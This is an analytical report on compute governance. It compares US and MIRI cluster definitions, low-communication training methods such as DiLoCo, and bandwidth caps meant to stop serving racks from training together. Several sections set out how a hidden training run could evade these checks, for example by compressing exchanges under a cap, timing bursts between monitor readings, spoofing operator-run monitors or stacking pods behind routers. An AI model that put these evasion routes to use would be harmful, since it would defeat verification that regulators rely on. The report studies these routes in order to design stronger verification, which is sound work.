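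Some evidence suggests that serving gains little from a bigger fast network. Choi and colleagues modelled the decode phase of DeepSeek-V3 on H100-class chips, and their predictions came within 10% of measured running times. For groups of 64 chips, output per dollar usually peaked at 150 or 300 GB/s per chip, below the H100's 450 GB/s. Choosing the best speed raised it by 6–27%. Cheaper layouts without switches did better still, beating the switched scale-up network by 20.6–56.2%. At 50 GB/s, chips generally spent too long waiting.

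Enlarging the group to 256 chips lowered output per dollar when users could wait 40 milliseconds or more per token, partly because a switched network of that size needs a second layer of switches. Larger groups helped in some cases that required very fast replies. The study covers one model and leaves out prefill and very long individual requests, for which operators may want larger groups.

Running prefill and decode in separate pools gives operators a reason to link racks. Choi and colleagues put the key-value cache for an 8,192-token request at about one gigabyte. Sending it from one pool to the other takes 20 milliseconds at 50 GB/s and 80 milliseconds over a 100 Gbit/s link. A busy service would benefit from the faster link, but it needs that speed only between paired racks.

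An operator could build a serving hall in 2026 that looks quite different from a training hall, with very fast links within each rack and modest links between racks. But operators that want to move chips between training and serving, as Microsoft does, may pay for a hall-wide network that serving doesn't need.

### The definitions clause by clause

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2023), required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, this applied to clusters whose machines were in a single data centre, were connected by networking of over 100 Gbit/s, and had a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

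The department proposed a revised definition in the Federal Register (2024). MIRI's version appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty under which states would register and monitor every "covered chip cluster".

| Clause | Order 14110 | Commerce proposal | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A single data centre | No condition | Being in one place is sufficient |
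| Link speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 25 Gbit/s in total between servers is sufficient |
| Computing speed | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20, without sparsity | Over 16 H100-equivalents |
| Memory | No condition | No condition | Over 1,280 GB is an alternative to computing speed |
| Duty | Report the cluster | Notify every quarter and answer questions | Register and accept monitoring |

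The order required a cluster's machines to be "transitively connected", meaning that if server A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster. This wording covers ordinary switched networks, in which few machines are directly linked to each other. It also covers oversubscribed networks, because the order set no minimum for bisection bandwidth.

Neither US text specifies how to measure the 100 or 300 Gbit/s. An operator could give each chip four separate 200 Gbit/s links, for a total of 800 Gbit/s. If the threshold applies to each link, the Commerce definition wouldn't cover that network. MIRI avoids the ambiguity by adding up the bandwidth between servers.

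The order also didn't specify a number format. In 16-bit arithmetic, 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s or 40,000 GB200s. In 8-bit arithmetic, half as many are enough. Commerce excluded sparsity, a feature that lets chips skip some zeros and doubles their advertised speed, and specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. But it didn't specify a number format either, so the same hall could fall above or below the threshold depending on the format used.

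Commerce's biggest change was to drop the single-data-centre condition, so that an operator couldn't avoid reporting by dividing a cluster between two linked buildings. The order had also used the same cluster test in its rules for cloud companies that rent computing to foreign customers. Under those rules, a model counted only if it took more than 10^26 operations to train and was trained on a cluster that met the test, so a training run spread over two sites would not have counted.

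The computing threshold in both texts was high. A cluster with half the threshold speed would not have met the cluster test, but it could have finished a run of 10^26 operations in 58 days at 40% utilisation. The run would still have triggered a report, because both texts also covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Commerce expected its rules to apply to zero to 15 companies.

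Neither text is in force. A new order revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code, and a further order in the Federal Register (2025) directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110. The Commerce proposal wasn't final in November 2024, the date of the copy that AGORA summarises in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

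MIRI's threshold is about 6,300 times lower than the order's, measured in 16-bit arithmetic. The draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring of those above 10^22. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP and 18 days to reach 10^22. MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre, so ordinary people wouldn't break the rule by accident.

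The original definition counted only computing speed, so an evader could train across many small unregistered groups that synchronise rarely. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) introduced the 1,280-gigabyte memory limit to make that harder. The limit matters most for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. By the specifications Xu and colleagues list, an unregistered group could contain twelve AMD MI300X chips under the original definition but only six under the new one. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles an evader's costs and forces the evader to use five times as many groups.

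MIRI's definition of a covered chip cluster includes three ordinary H100 servers in the same building, even if they aren't used for training. The definition sets which chips inspectors watch, and the treaty relies on other methods to find out what those chips are used for.

### Rules that measure the model instead

The main frontier AI laws now in force don't define a cluster. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes the law as placing the duties on whoever "trained or initiated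 the training" of the model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also sets its scope by training compute.

Rules of this kind burden inference fleets as little as possible, because running a finished model adds nothing to its training total. They also avoid every ambiguity about network links and buildings. But a developer's stated total is hard to verify. A regulator who doubts it has to ask which chips did the training and what the developer's other chips were doing, and the laws' definitions don't help the regulator decide where to look.

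A more recent federal definition does apply to facilities, but it doesn't separate training from inference. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an order from July 2025, covers projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data. The order is meant to speed up construction, which doesn't require distinguishing between these uses. One hundred megawatts would run about 92,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio of chips to power in OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

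### Three halls compared

Three hypothetical halls each hold about 100,000 GB200 chips. The first is used for training, and every chip has a 400 Gbit/s link to a shared network. The second has 1,400 separate racks of 72 chips, all serving users. Each rack contains 18 servers, and each server's only link outside the rack is a 100 Gbit/s front-end connection. The third hall has the same racks and users as the second, but the operator has added a network like the training hall's.

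| Definition | Training hall | Separate serving racks | Serving racks on a fast shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | Covered | Not covered, if the limit applies to each link | Covered |
| Commerce proposal | Covered | Not covered, if the limit applies to each link | Covered |
| MIRI draft treaty | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act and SB 53 | Depends on the model trained there | Serving is not covered | Serving is not covered |

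The training hall has a theoretical speed of 2.5 × 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, well over the US threshold. With 100,000 H100s instead, it would reach 9.9 × 10^19 and fall just short, although in 8-bit arithmetic it would reach nearly double the threshold.

A single rack from the second hall has less than 0.2% of the computing speed that the US definitions require, but it is equivalent to 182 H100s, or eleven times MIRI's threshold. The draft treaty lists this model of rack as an example of a covered cluster. The hall could also easily lose its US exemption. If the operator upgraded the front-end links to 200 Gbit/s, Order 14110 would have treated the entire hall as one cluster, even though each chip's share of the links would be only 50 Gbit/s, an eighth of what the training hall provides. Counting each rack's 18 links together would have the same effect without any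 upgrade.

All three cluster definitions cover the third hall, even if its chips are only ever used for inference. That is the right result for a rule about capability, because the operator could start a training run there just by changing software. The operator would have to install thousands of switches and hundreds of thousands of links before it could train at full speed in the second hall, and inspectors would almost certainly notice them on a return visit.

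A better definition would use the total bandwidth leaving each group of chips, over every network, divided by the number of chips in the group. That figure is 25 Gbit/s per chip in the second hall and 425 in the third, so a limit between them would separate the two halls however the operator arranged its cables. The second hall could still be used for training. At 25 Gbit/s per chip, the gradient exchange that takes 0.6 seconds in the training hall would take ten seconds, which would slow training greatly if the chips synchronise every few seconds but only slightly if they synchronise every hour.

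## Training across loosely connected groups of chips

Targeted coverage is based on the assumption that frontier training needs one tightly connected cluster, but operators have begun to move away from that at the largest scale. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in a single building. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company used more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings for Llama 4. Those chips still synchronised at every training step, over fast private links. Other developers have trained over ordinary internet connections by synchronising rarely, but so far only with much smaller models. An inspector who judges each hall separately could miss either kind of run.

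### Local steps and shared updates

The best-known method of low-communication training is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which a Google DeepMind team introduced in 2023. As in data parallelism, the operator divides its chips into groups that each train a complete copy of the model on different text.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. All groups start from the same weights, and each trains alone for a fixed number of ordinary steps, usually written H, so their weights diverge. Each group then subtracts its current weights from its starting weights to get the total change over the H steps. The groups average these changes, and a second optimizer uses the average to update the shared weights. This optimizer also carries over some of the direction of earlier updates, which produces a much better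 model than averaging the weights alone. The groups then copy the new weights and begin another round.

The accumulated change is the same size as a gradient, so exchanging it every H steps instead of every step divides average traffic by H. If each group sends two terabytes per exchange for a trillion-weight model and each step takes four seconds, its traffic averages at least 500 GB/s when the groups synchronise at every step, 5 GB/s when H is 100, and 1 GB/s when H is 500. The last rate is 8 Gbit/s, less than a tenth of the capacity of one server's 100 Gbit/s front-end link.

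Only the average falls this way. If the groups stop and wait for the exchange, they still have to move two terabytes at once, and a slow link leaves the chips idle. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different steps while the chips keep computing. Developers can also send fewer bits per number. In Google's tests on a model with two billion weights, cutting each number from 16 bits to 4 raised the error on unseen text by only 0.09%, but cutting it to 2 bits raised the error by 32%.

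Each group still needs fast links between its chips, because DiLoCo replaces only the exchange between copies of the model. Tensor and expert parallelism within a group need as much bandwidth as before.

### The cost in learning

Training makes somewhat less efficient use of compute when groups of chips run separately between synchronizations. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the original DiLoCo experiments used up to 500 local steps between synchronizations with only a small loss in performance. The number of groups seems to matter more. Drawing on a later scaling study, Epoch AI estimates that training across eight groups instead of one takes 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same performance. Extending the trend to 10,000 groups gives a factor of six.

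Google's newer results are better. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a two-billion-weight model both by ordinary data parallelism and with eight loosely connected groups. After 26 billion tokens, the ordinary method averaged 55.1 on seven text benchmarks and the eight groups averaged 54.4. After 1.3 trillion tokens, the averages were 64.5 and 64.9. Raising the training text from 260 billion to 1.3 trillion tokens had improved the ordinary method's score by 2.7 points. At that rate, a 1.5-fold loss of compute should have lowered the eight groups' score by about 0.7 points, but they scored no lower than the ordinary method. The benchmarks are too noisy to rule out a small penalty, and scores fell slightly with 16 groups.

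If the penalty grows with the number of groups, it favours operators with a few large halls. By Epoch AI's trend, four halls would need about 1.3 times the compute of a single cluster, and a serving hall with 1,400 separate racks, each training its own copy, would need about four times the compute of a single cluster. The estimate for racks extrapolates far beyond any experiment, but the trend suggests that a few large halls could make a good training cluster and that isolated serving racks would make a poor one, even with DiLoCo.

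### Training over the internet

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe the largest well-documented training run over the internet. They trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens. An average of 17 groups contributed to each update. Each group had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips in one place, which have enough memory to count as a covered cluster under MIRI's draft treaty. In each round the groups trained for 20 minutes, or 30 local steps, and then spent 70 seconds exchanging changes. The chips were therefore computing about 94.5% of the time, although the links carried at most 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up.

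Links that slow could not have carried the full changes, so each group sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, at two bits each. This shrank the data more than 146-fold. Each group added what it had left out to its next round's changes, which is probably why two bits were enough here when they failed in Google's test.

The resulting model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary cluster and released in 2023, scored 65.6% in the same comparison. Covenant-72B is therefore respectable by the standards of three years earlier.

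Two earlier runs are also often cited. INTELLECT-1 has ten billion weights, and its groups synchronised every 38 minutes. Psyche Consilience shows that size alone is a poor guide to what these projects have achieved. It has 40 billion weights, but the checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2% on MMLU, where random guessing gets 25%.

The same caution applies to a newer training run of a model with 100 billion weights, which Cruz presents in *Orion-100B* as a test of whether the system works. The run used 48 older A100 chips across five American data centres and split each copy of the model into 16 consecutive stages, with one chip per stage. It reached about 65% of the training speed of chips in one place, which is impressive for pipeline parallelism over the internet. It stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens. At its speed of 9,000 tokens a second, training on two trillion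 tokens would take seven years.

The table estimates each run's compute using the usual rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token, and compares it with the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Links between groups | Training FLOP | Grok 4's total compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Ordinary internet | 6 × 10^22 | 8,300 times larger |
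| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Ordinary internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1,700 times larger |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 500 Mbit/s down, 110 up | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,100 times larger |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 1,322 Mbit/s down, 856 up (median) | 7 × 10^20 | 760,000 times larger |

This gap is probably due more to a shortage of chips than to slow links. Epoch AI thinks bandwidth would allow much larger training runs over the internet, but doubts that volunteer and start-up networks can gather enough chips for them. These networks' runs have been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. They would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but Epoch AI doesn't expect that to happen this decade. Someone training in secret at many small sites would also struggle to gather enough chips, and would have to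 buy them without attracting attention.

### Google's version for unreliable hardware

Even without training over the internet, Google has reason to loosen the connections between its chips, because one faulty part can hold up a whole synchronised run. Earlier versions of DiLoCo still made every group of chips wait for the slowest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind announced in April 2026, removes that wait and lets the other groups keep training when one fails. A central program running on ordinary processors collects fragments of the model from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and sends back the updated fragments.

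The announcement, Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026), reports that under heavy hardware failures, Decoupled DiLoCo achieved 88% goodput, the share of the chips' time that goes into useful training, while ordinary data parallelism achieved 27%. The full paper shows that these figures come from a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so that some chip fails every 26 seconds. The real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips.

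The 27% is also a weak baseline, because it comes from a system that can't continue with fewer chips after a failure. Google already has "elastic" software that can, which scored 58%.

| Simulated chips | Ordinary training | Elastic training | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

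The gain over elastic training is about 11% at 150,000 chips and roughly 50% at 1.2 million. If real hardware behaves like the simulation, companies will have a commercial reason to spread their largest training runs across loosely connected groups of chips, whatever regulators do.

Google also tested the method over long distances on real hardware, training a model with 12 billion weights using eight groups in four regions of the United States, over links of 2–5 Gbit/s. Training ran more than 20 times faster than with ordinary synchronisation over the same links. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call that comparison somewhat contrived, since nobody planning a serious run would give the ordinary method so little bandwidth. More usefully, the run was about as fast as one with all eight groups in the same data centre.

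In another experiment, the team imitated a day–night cycle in which extra chips at distant sites become free for part of the time. With 25% more chips in those periods, Decoupled DiLoCo finished training a small model in 90% of the normal time. Ordinary training took 7% longer than normal, because it spent time bringing in new chips and synchronising over long distances. An operator with spare serving capacity at night could therefore add it to a training run elsewhere without first building a hall-wide network around it.

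### One operator joining its own halls

A company that connects its own large halls over private fibre already has the chips and can pay for fast links, unlike a network of small sites on the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* calls the company's approach "distributed" training and reserves "decentralised" for community projects with no central coordinator, because policy discussions often confuse the two.

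Frontier developers already commonly split training across buildings or data centres. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and OpenAI used several data centres for GPT-4.5, although it hasn't published the distances between them. Meta has given the most detail. Li and colleagues describe buildings tens of kilometres apart, joined by networks oversubscribed by ratios of 3:1 to 8:1. Only 11.3% of the run's traffic passed between buildings. The engineers kept the most communication-heavy kinds of parallelism inside each building and sent mainly gradients and weights over the longer links, where most of the delay could overlap with computation.

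Meta did this without DiLoCo, even though it has a strong incentive to save bandwidth. Its engineers say they consider only methods that leave the mathematics of training unchanged, so that slower networks don't create new problems for the people developing the model.

Training across regions hundreds of kilometres apart is less well established. Nvidia has tested a 340-billion-weight model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Meta built a testbed with spools of up to 500 kilometres of fibre and combined its measurements with simulations of 100,000 GPUs. Li and colleagues found that data parallelism across the long links works best for ordinary dense models. For mixture-of-experts models with many experts, the gradients become so large that pipeline parallelism can work better. The traffic between halls would then be intermediate results passing from one block of layers to the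 next, so a verifier who looked only for model-sized exchanges between copies could miss the training.

Nobody has yet attempted the largest version of this idea. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates whether 23 sites across the eastern United States could together use ten gigawatts of power to train a hypothetical model with 72 trillion weights. The sites would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the total used to train Grok 4.

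The calculation assumes ordinary synchronisation at every step. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, each step takes about five seconds, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for exchanging gradients, to keep the added training time to 5% or less. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The rest of the quarter-second is enough to send the gradients if the links between neighbouring sites carry six petabits (six million gigabits) a second. That is 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, but the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

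DiLoCo could make the links far smaller. Spreading each exchange over 100 steps would cut the required capacity to about 2.3 terabits a second, which is under 5% of what one pair of fibres can carry in Epoch AI's design. The original plan needs about 120 pairs. However, if the learning penalty follows Epoch AI's trend, 23 groups would need about 1.8 times as much compute, which would cost far more than the fibre. A company would therefore lay the cable unless it wanted to conceal the connection, in which case it might accept the penalty. The penalty may be very small if Google's better results hold for very large models.

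Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power, because separate sites bring more failures, more permits and more complicated engineering. Above ten gigawatts, it expects them to spread across multiple sites.

### The dispute over cluster-based rules

Some argue that distributed training weakens cluster-based rules because these rules depend on someone recognising the cluster. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that a developer could divide a run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees anything large enough to report, and could vary the timing of exchanges to hide their pattern. MIRI's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers might arrange their hardware to escape registration and monitoring. Google's 12-billion-weight run used links far below the 100 and 300 Gbit/s limits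 in the two US cluster definitions, which suggests that such limits will become outdated.

Pooling could also bring in new operators. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, find that distributed training adds no chips but could make European clusters that are individually too small for frontier work usable together. They count about 123,000 H100-equivalents in Europe at the start of 2026. Their count is probably incomplete, since their figure for the entire United States is lower than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone. Even so, 123,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about four months at 40% utilisation.

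Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the governance of computing power, think the fears are overstated. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reported in 2025 their argument that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier training, however they spread it out. A government could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of computing, and could expose a training run divided among several providers by sharing that information. Secret sites would still be large, and connecting them would require conspicuous construction work.

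The argument about ownership is persuasive, and the small scale of internet training supports it. The argument about construction is weaker. It holds for a network like the one in Epoch AI's study, but Google's run needed only the sort of capacity that data centres can get from existing connections. Large operators also have fibre between their sites for other purposes. According to Transformer, Microsoft alone had signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres.

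Heim and Pilz show that a regulator can probably still work out which companies are able to train a frontier model. Under targeted coverage, which treats inference fleets lightly, the regulator must also decide which of a known company's halls could take part in the training. The company may have ten halls with fast internal networks and modest links between them, and knowing who owns them doesn't reveal whether they are training one model together or serving ten groups of users.

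A regulator therefore can't safely grant light treatment to an operator's halls one at a time. It would need to consider all the halls that share a network and count the links between them, including slow ones. The case for exempting isolated serving racks is stronger, as long as splitting a training run among hundreds of groups remains expensive. Reinforcement learning may weaken even that case, because it needs fewer exchanges between chips than ordinary training does. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that researchers did not yet understand its effects well.

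## Capping bandwidth so that chips can serve but not train together

Even isolated serving racks have far more network capacity than serving requires. In the hypothetical hall of separate racks, each chip's share of the links leaving its rack was 25 Gbit/s, while text prompts and replies for all 72 chips together might take about 12 Mbit/s. An operator could use the spare capacity to train with methods that rarely synchronise.

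A bandwidth cap removes the spare network capacity that chips would need to train together. The operator groups its chips into pods, each with fast internal links and enough memory to run a whole model, and equipment at the edge of each pod limits the data going in and out. Prompts and replies are small enough to pass, but gradients are thousands of times larger, so the pods can't easily train a model together. A verifier can check the arrangement by inspecting cables and network equipment, without seeing any code, weights or users' prompts.

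### From fixed sets to retrofitted pods

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, introduced the idea in 2024 under the name "fixed set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how it might work in newly made chips. Each chip would be authorised to use fast links only with the other chips in its pod. A root of trust (a protected component that verifies the rest of the hardware) would check for altered firmware or extra chips, and the chips would stop working if it found any.

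They also describe an "adjustable cap", which has no predefined pods. Every chip carries a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of each chip it exchanges data with, and connects to no more than a permitted number of other chips. A regulator could raise or lower that number later.

Both versions need new chips that can resist tampering by their owners. Fixed sets are also hard to maintain, because chips fail regularly in large clusters and a pod that rejects unfamiliar chips will also reject replacements. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chips could get around limits on direct chip-to-chip links by sending data through the server's ordinary processor, though more slowly.

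Scher and Thiergart moved the limit from the chip to the network equipment around the pod. This covers traffic by either route and works with chips that operators already own. The equipment would have a physical switch with two settings, perhaps 1 Mbit/s for serving and 400 Gbit/s for other work. Security cameras and occasional visits would show which setting was in use. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within two years if inspectors can enter the building. The limits would be easy to reverse, which they count as an advantage if large training runs become safe and a weakness if a government abandons its commitments.

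### A worked limit for 128-chip pods

Scher and Thiergart use Llama 3.1 405B to illustrate how to set the cap. Meta used 128 H100s for each copy of the model during most of its training, so they take 128 chips as the pod size. They then estimate how much data would enter a pod and how much would leave it.

| Traffic per pod | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 405 billion gradients × 2 bytes, every 6.2 seconds | 131 GB/s |
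| Reading prompts | 40,000 tokens a second × 17 bits | 85 kB/s |
| Writing replies | 8,000 tokens a second × 17 bits | 17 kB/s |
| Low-communication training | 131 GB/s ÷ 10,000 | 13.1 MB/s |
| Suggested cap | 13.1 MB/s ÷ about 100 | 125 kB/s, or 1 Mbit/s |

Seventeen bits are enough to identify any token in Llama's vocabulary of 128,000. The token rates are Meta's results on 16 chips, multiplied by eight. By these figures, ordinary training needs 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as serving.

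Scher and Thiergart allow for the possibility that a party hiding a training run could cut traffic a hundredfold by synchronising less often and another hundredfold by compressing the gradients. They had little evidence for this in 2024. Synchronising every 500 steps had worked well for a model with 150 million weights, but with 1.1 billion weights the results were slightly worse at 125 steps and worse still at 500. The compression figure came from fine-tuning. Newer results support the overall assumption fairly well, since Covenant-72B's developers cut traffic about 4,400-fold using the same two methods.

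Their estimate for serving is more outdated. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a project by Sarbakysh and Moskvin that MIRI published in July 2026, repeats the calculation for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes each, its gradients total 1.342 TB. A pod that sends and receives that amount every ten seconds moves about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes a second, which they round down to 10^11. For serving, they assume 72 chips that each process 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes per token. That makes 1.4 million bytes a second, or roughly 10^6.

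The 100,000-fold gap depends on full synchronisation at every step, 16-bit gradients and text-only serving. If low-communication training cuts the traffic 10,000-fold, as in Scher and Thiergart's example, the hidden run needs only 13.4 MB/s in each direction. A cap just high enough for serving would then slow the run about ninefold, well short of the hundredfold slowdown Scher and Thiergart wanted. Keeping the 1 Mbit/s cap would preserve that slowdown but hold the rack to less than a tenth of its serving speed, unless the operator compressed the text heavily, which they think is possible.

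An operator might also use pipeline parallelism to divide one very large model among the pods. Scher and Thiergart consider 128 pods training a model 128 times as deep as Llama, with each pod passing 5,000 numbers per token to the next. A 1 Mbit/s link would carry 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. Meta trained Llama at 2.6 million tokens a second, so Scher and Thiergart describe the capped run, with compression, as about 2,000 times slower.

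That comparison overstates the effect of the cap, because a deeper model also needs more arithmetic per token. If this model needed 128 times as much as Llama, the same chips would reach only about 20,000 tokens a second without the cap, and the slowdown from the cap would be 16-fold. But hundredfold compression is a generous assumption for these intermediate results. With fourfold compression, the slowdown would be about 400-fold.

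### What the MIRI prototype measured

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers rented from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Each had two Nvidia A100 chips, and a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link connected the servers. A small program on each server read the server's network counters and sent the readings to a central database every 15 seconds. Another program raised an alert when traffic passed a set level.

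Training either Llama 3.1 8B or a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion weights across all four chips produced traffic between the servers that averaged 2 to 3 GB/s. In the serving tests, Llama 2 70B produced about 10 kB/s while answering text prompts, and an image generator handling one request every two seconds reached 700 kB/s. Short video clips produced less traffic than images because the chips spent much longer computing each one.

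They concluded that a hard cap of 1 MB/s would stop the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time while leaving enough bandwidth for all three kinds of serving. But image serving at half a request a second on a handful of 2020-era chips already used 70% of the cap, so faster hardware would need a higher one.

They also tried to evade detection with DiLoCo, letting each server train Llama 8B alone for 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The link was mostly idle, but each exchange produced a spike of 150 to 200 MB/s, easily enough to trigger the alert. A hard cap would also have been a serious obstacle, since sending 100 GB at 1 MB/s takes 28 hours. The ordinary run lasted about an hour and a half, judging by its traffic figures.

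This was a mild attack, however, because the exchanges weren't compressed. Compressing them a hundredfold would leave 1 GB to send. Spread evenly over an hour and a half, that is about 200 kB/s, less than the image generator used. This would also stay under the prototype's separate alert threshold of 2 GB in an hour.

An 8-billion-weight model is the easiest case for an evader, but the published figures for Covenant-72B suggest that a much larger model could also have been trained under the cap. The speed of its links limited each group to receiving about 4.4 GB in each round's 70-second exchange. At 1 MB/s in each direction, the exchange would have taken up to 73 minutes, and the whole run would have lasted four to five times as long. The delay might deter a company in a hurry, but it probably wouldn't deter a state.

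Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge other limits of the prototype. The models were small, the servers lacked the fast internal links of production machines, and the serving tests left out common techniques such as reusing the key-value cache. The monitor covered the main network port and the links inside each server, but not any management network. An operator could also time bursts to fall between the 15-second readings and avoid detection until the hourly total revealed them.

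The biggest weakness is that all the monitoring software ran on machines the operator controls. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the system "trivially spoofable" for that reason. They present it as a cheap way for companies to build confidence, and say engineers could install it in a couple of person-weeks. It would help an honest operator show that its serving traffic is low, but it would do little to detect training that an operator wants to hide.

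### Adding random routing

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, published by Lucid Computing in August 2026, proposes a more elaborate design. Lucid Computing develops verification technology commercially. Nobody has built the design or tried to defeat it, and the company produced its numerical estimates with an AI model, Claude Fable.

Each pod would be one rack of 72 GB200 chips, with traffic capped at 1 Gbit/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. Lucid Computing calculates that a rack could read at most 450,000 tokens a second, or about 6 MB/s of text, including the data that encryption and message formatting add. Requests full of images could raise this to 30–60 MB/s. The cap is about twice the highest of these figures, so operators should hardly notice it.

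That comfort comes from a limit 1,000 times looser than Scher and Thiergart's, which also leaves much more room for pipeline parallelism. Lucid Computing therefore adds a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen pod. The operator and the verifier agree on the router's design, and pods can't contact each other directly. If 100 pods share a router, a message intended for one of them has a 1% chance of reaching it on each attempt.

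The estimates assume a hypothetical model with 60 trillion weights, ten times the size that Lucid Computing assumes for today's frontier models. Training it takes 480 TB of memory at eight bytes per weight. A rack has 30.5 TB, including its slower memory, so one copy of the model needs 16 racks. For each token, about 32 kB of data crosses each of the 15 boundaries between racks on the forward pass, and again on the backward pass.

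Without a cap, each rack would contribute 12,000 tokens a second to the run. At 30 crossings per token and 32 kB per crossing, that requires roughly 94 times the bandwidth of the capped link. Only one rack in 16 holds the layers that a given message needs, so random routing raises the slowdown to about 1,500-fold. Fourfold compression reduces it to about 370-fold, which Lucid Computing rounds to "at least 350".

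The slowdown could be smaller than that figure. The calculation uses 10^16 8-bit operations a second for each GB200, which is the chip's speed with sparsity. Training can't normally use sparsity, and without it the chips run at half that speed. Slower chips lose less by waiting for the network, so the slowdown drops to a factor of around 190. Lucid Computing's own estimate, without this correction, is a factor of 140 if two further advances in model design and compression succeed.

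The slowdown also depends on who decides which pods share a router. An operator could put 100 pods that all hold the same layers behind one router, and then it wouldn't matter which of them received a message. Lucid Computing estimates that the slowdown in that case could be as low as a factor of 25. It proposes that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. Each reshuffle would force a cheating operator to move tens of terabytes through the capped links, which would take 30 to 70 hours per pod.

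The estimate of total time is more reliable because it depends on the links, not chip speed. With fourfold compression, 10,000 racks would take about four years to train the 60-trillion-weight model on 40 trillion tokens. Those racks are equivalent to 1.8 million H100s, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's total computing power at the end of 2025.

### Models that fit inside a pod

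Lucid Computing designed its limits to stop the training of models larger than those the pods serve, and it leaves training within a single pod to other methods. It says the cap and the router would still prevent many pods from efficiently training a smaller model together, but its own figures suggest they would not.

Training a model with one trillion weights takes 8 TB of memory at eight bytes per weight, and a rack has 13.5 TB of fast memory, so each rack could hold a complete copy and use DiLoCo. The accumulated weight changes would come to 2 TB, or 20 GB after hundredfold compression, which the capped link could send in 160 seconds. If the racks synchronised every 20 minutes, as Covenant-72B's groups did, the cap would slow them by 13% or less.

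Random routing wouldn't help much either. Every rack in a DiLoCo run needs the same combined update, so a message is useful whichever rack receives it. Because replies aren't routed at random, a program outside the pods could easily collect each rack's changes. The main penalty for splitting the run would be the roughly fourfold loss in learning efficiency that Epoch AI's trend implies for 1,400 groups, well below a hundredfold.

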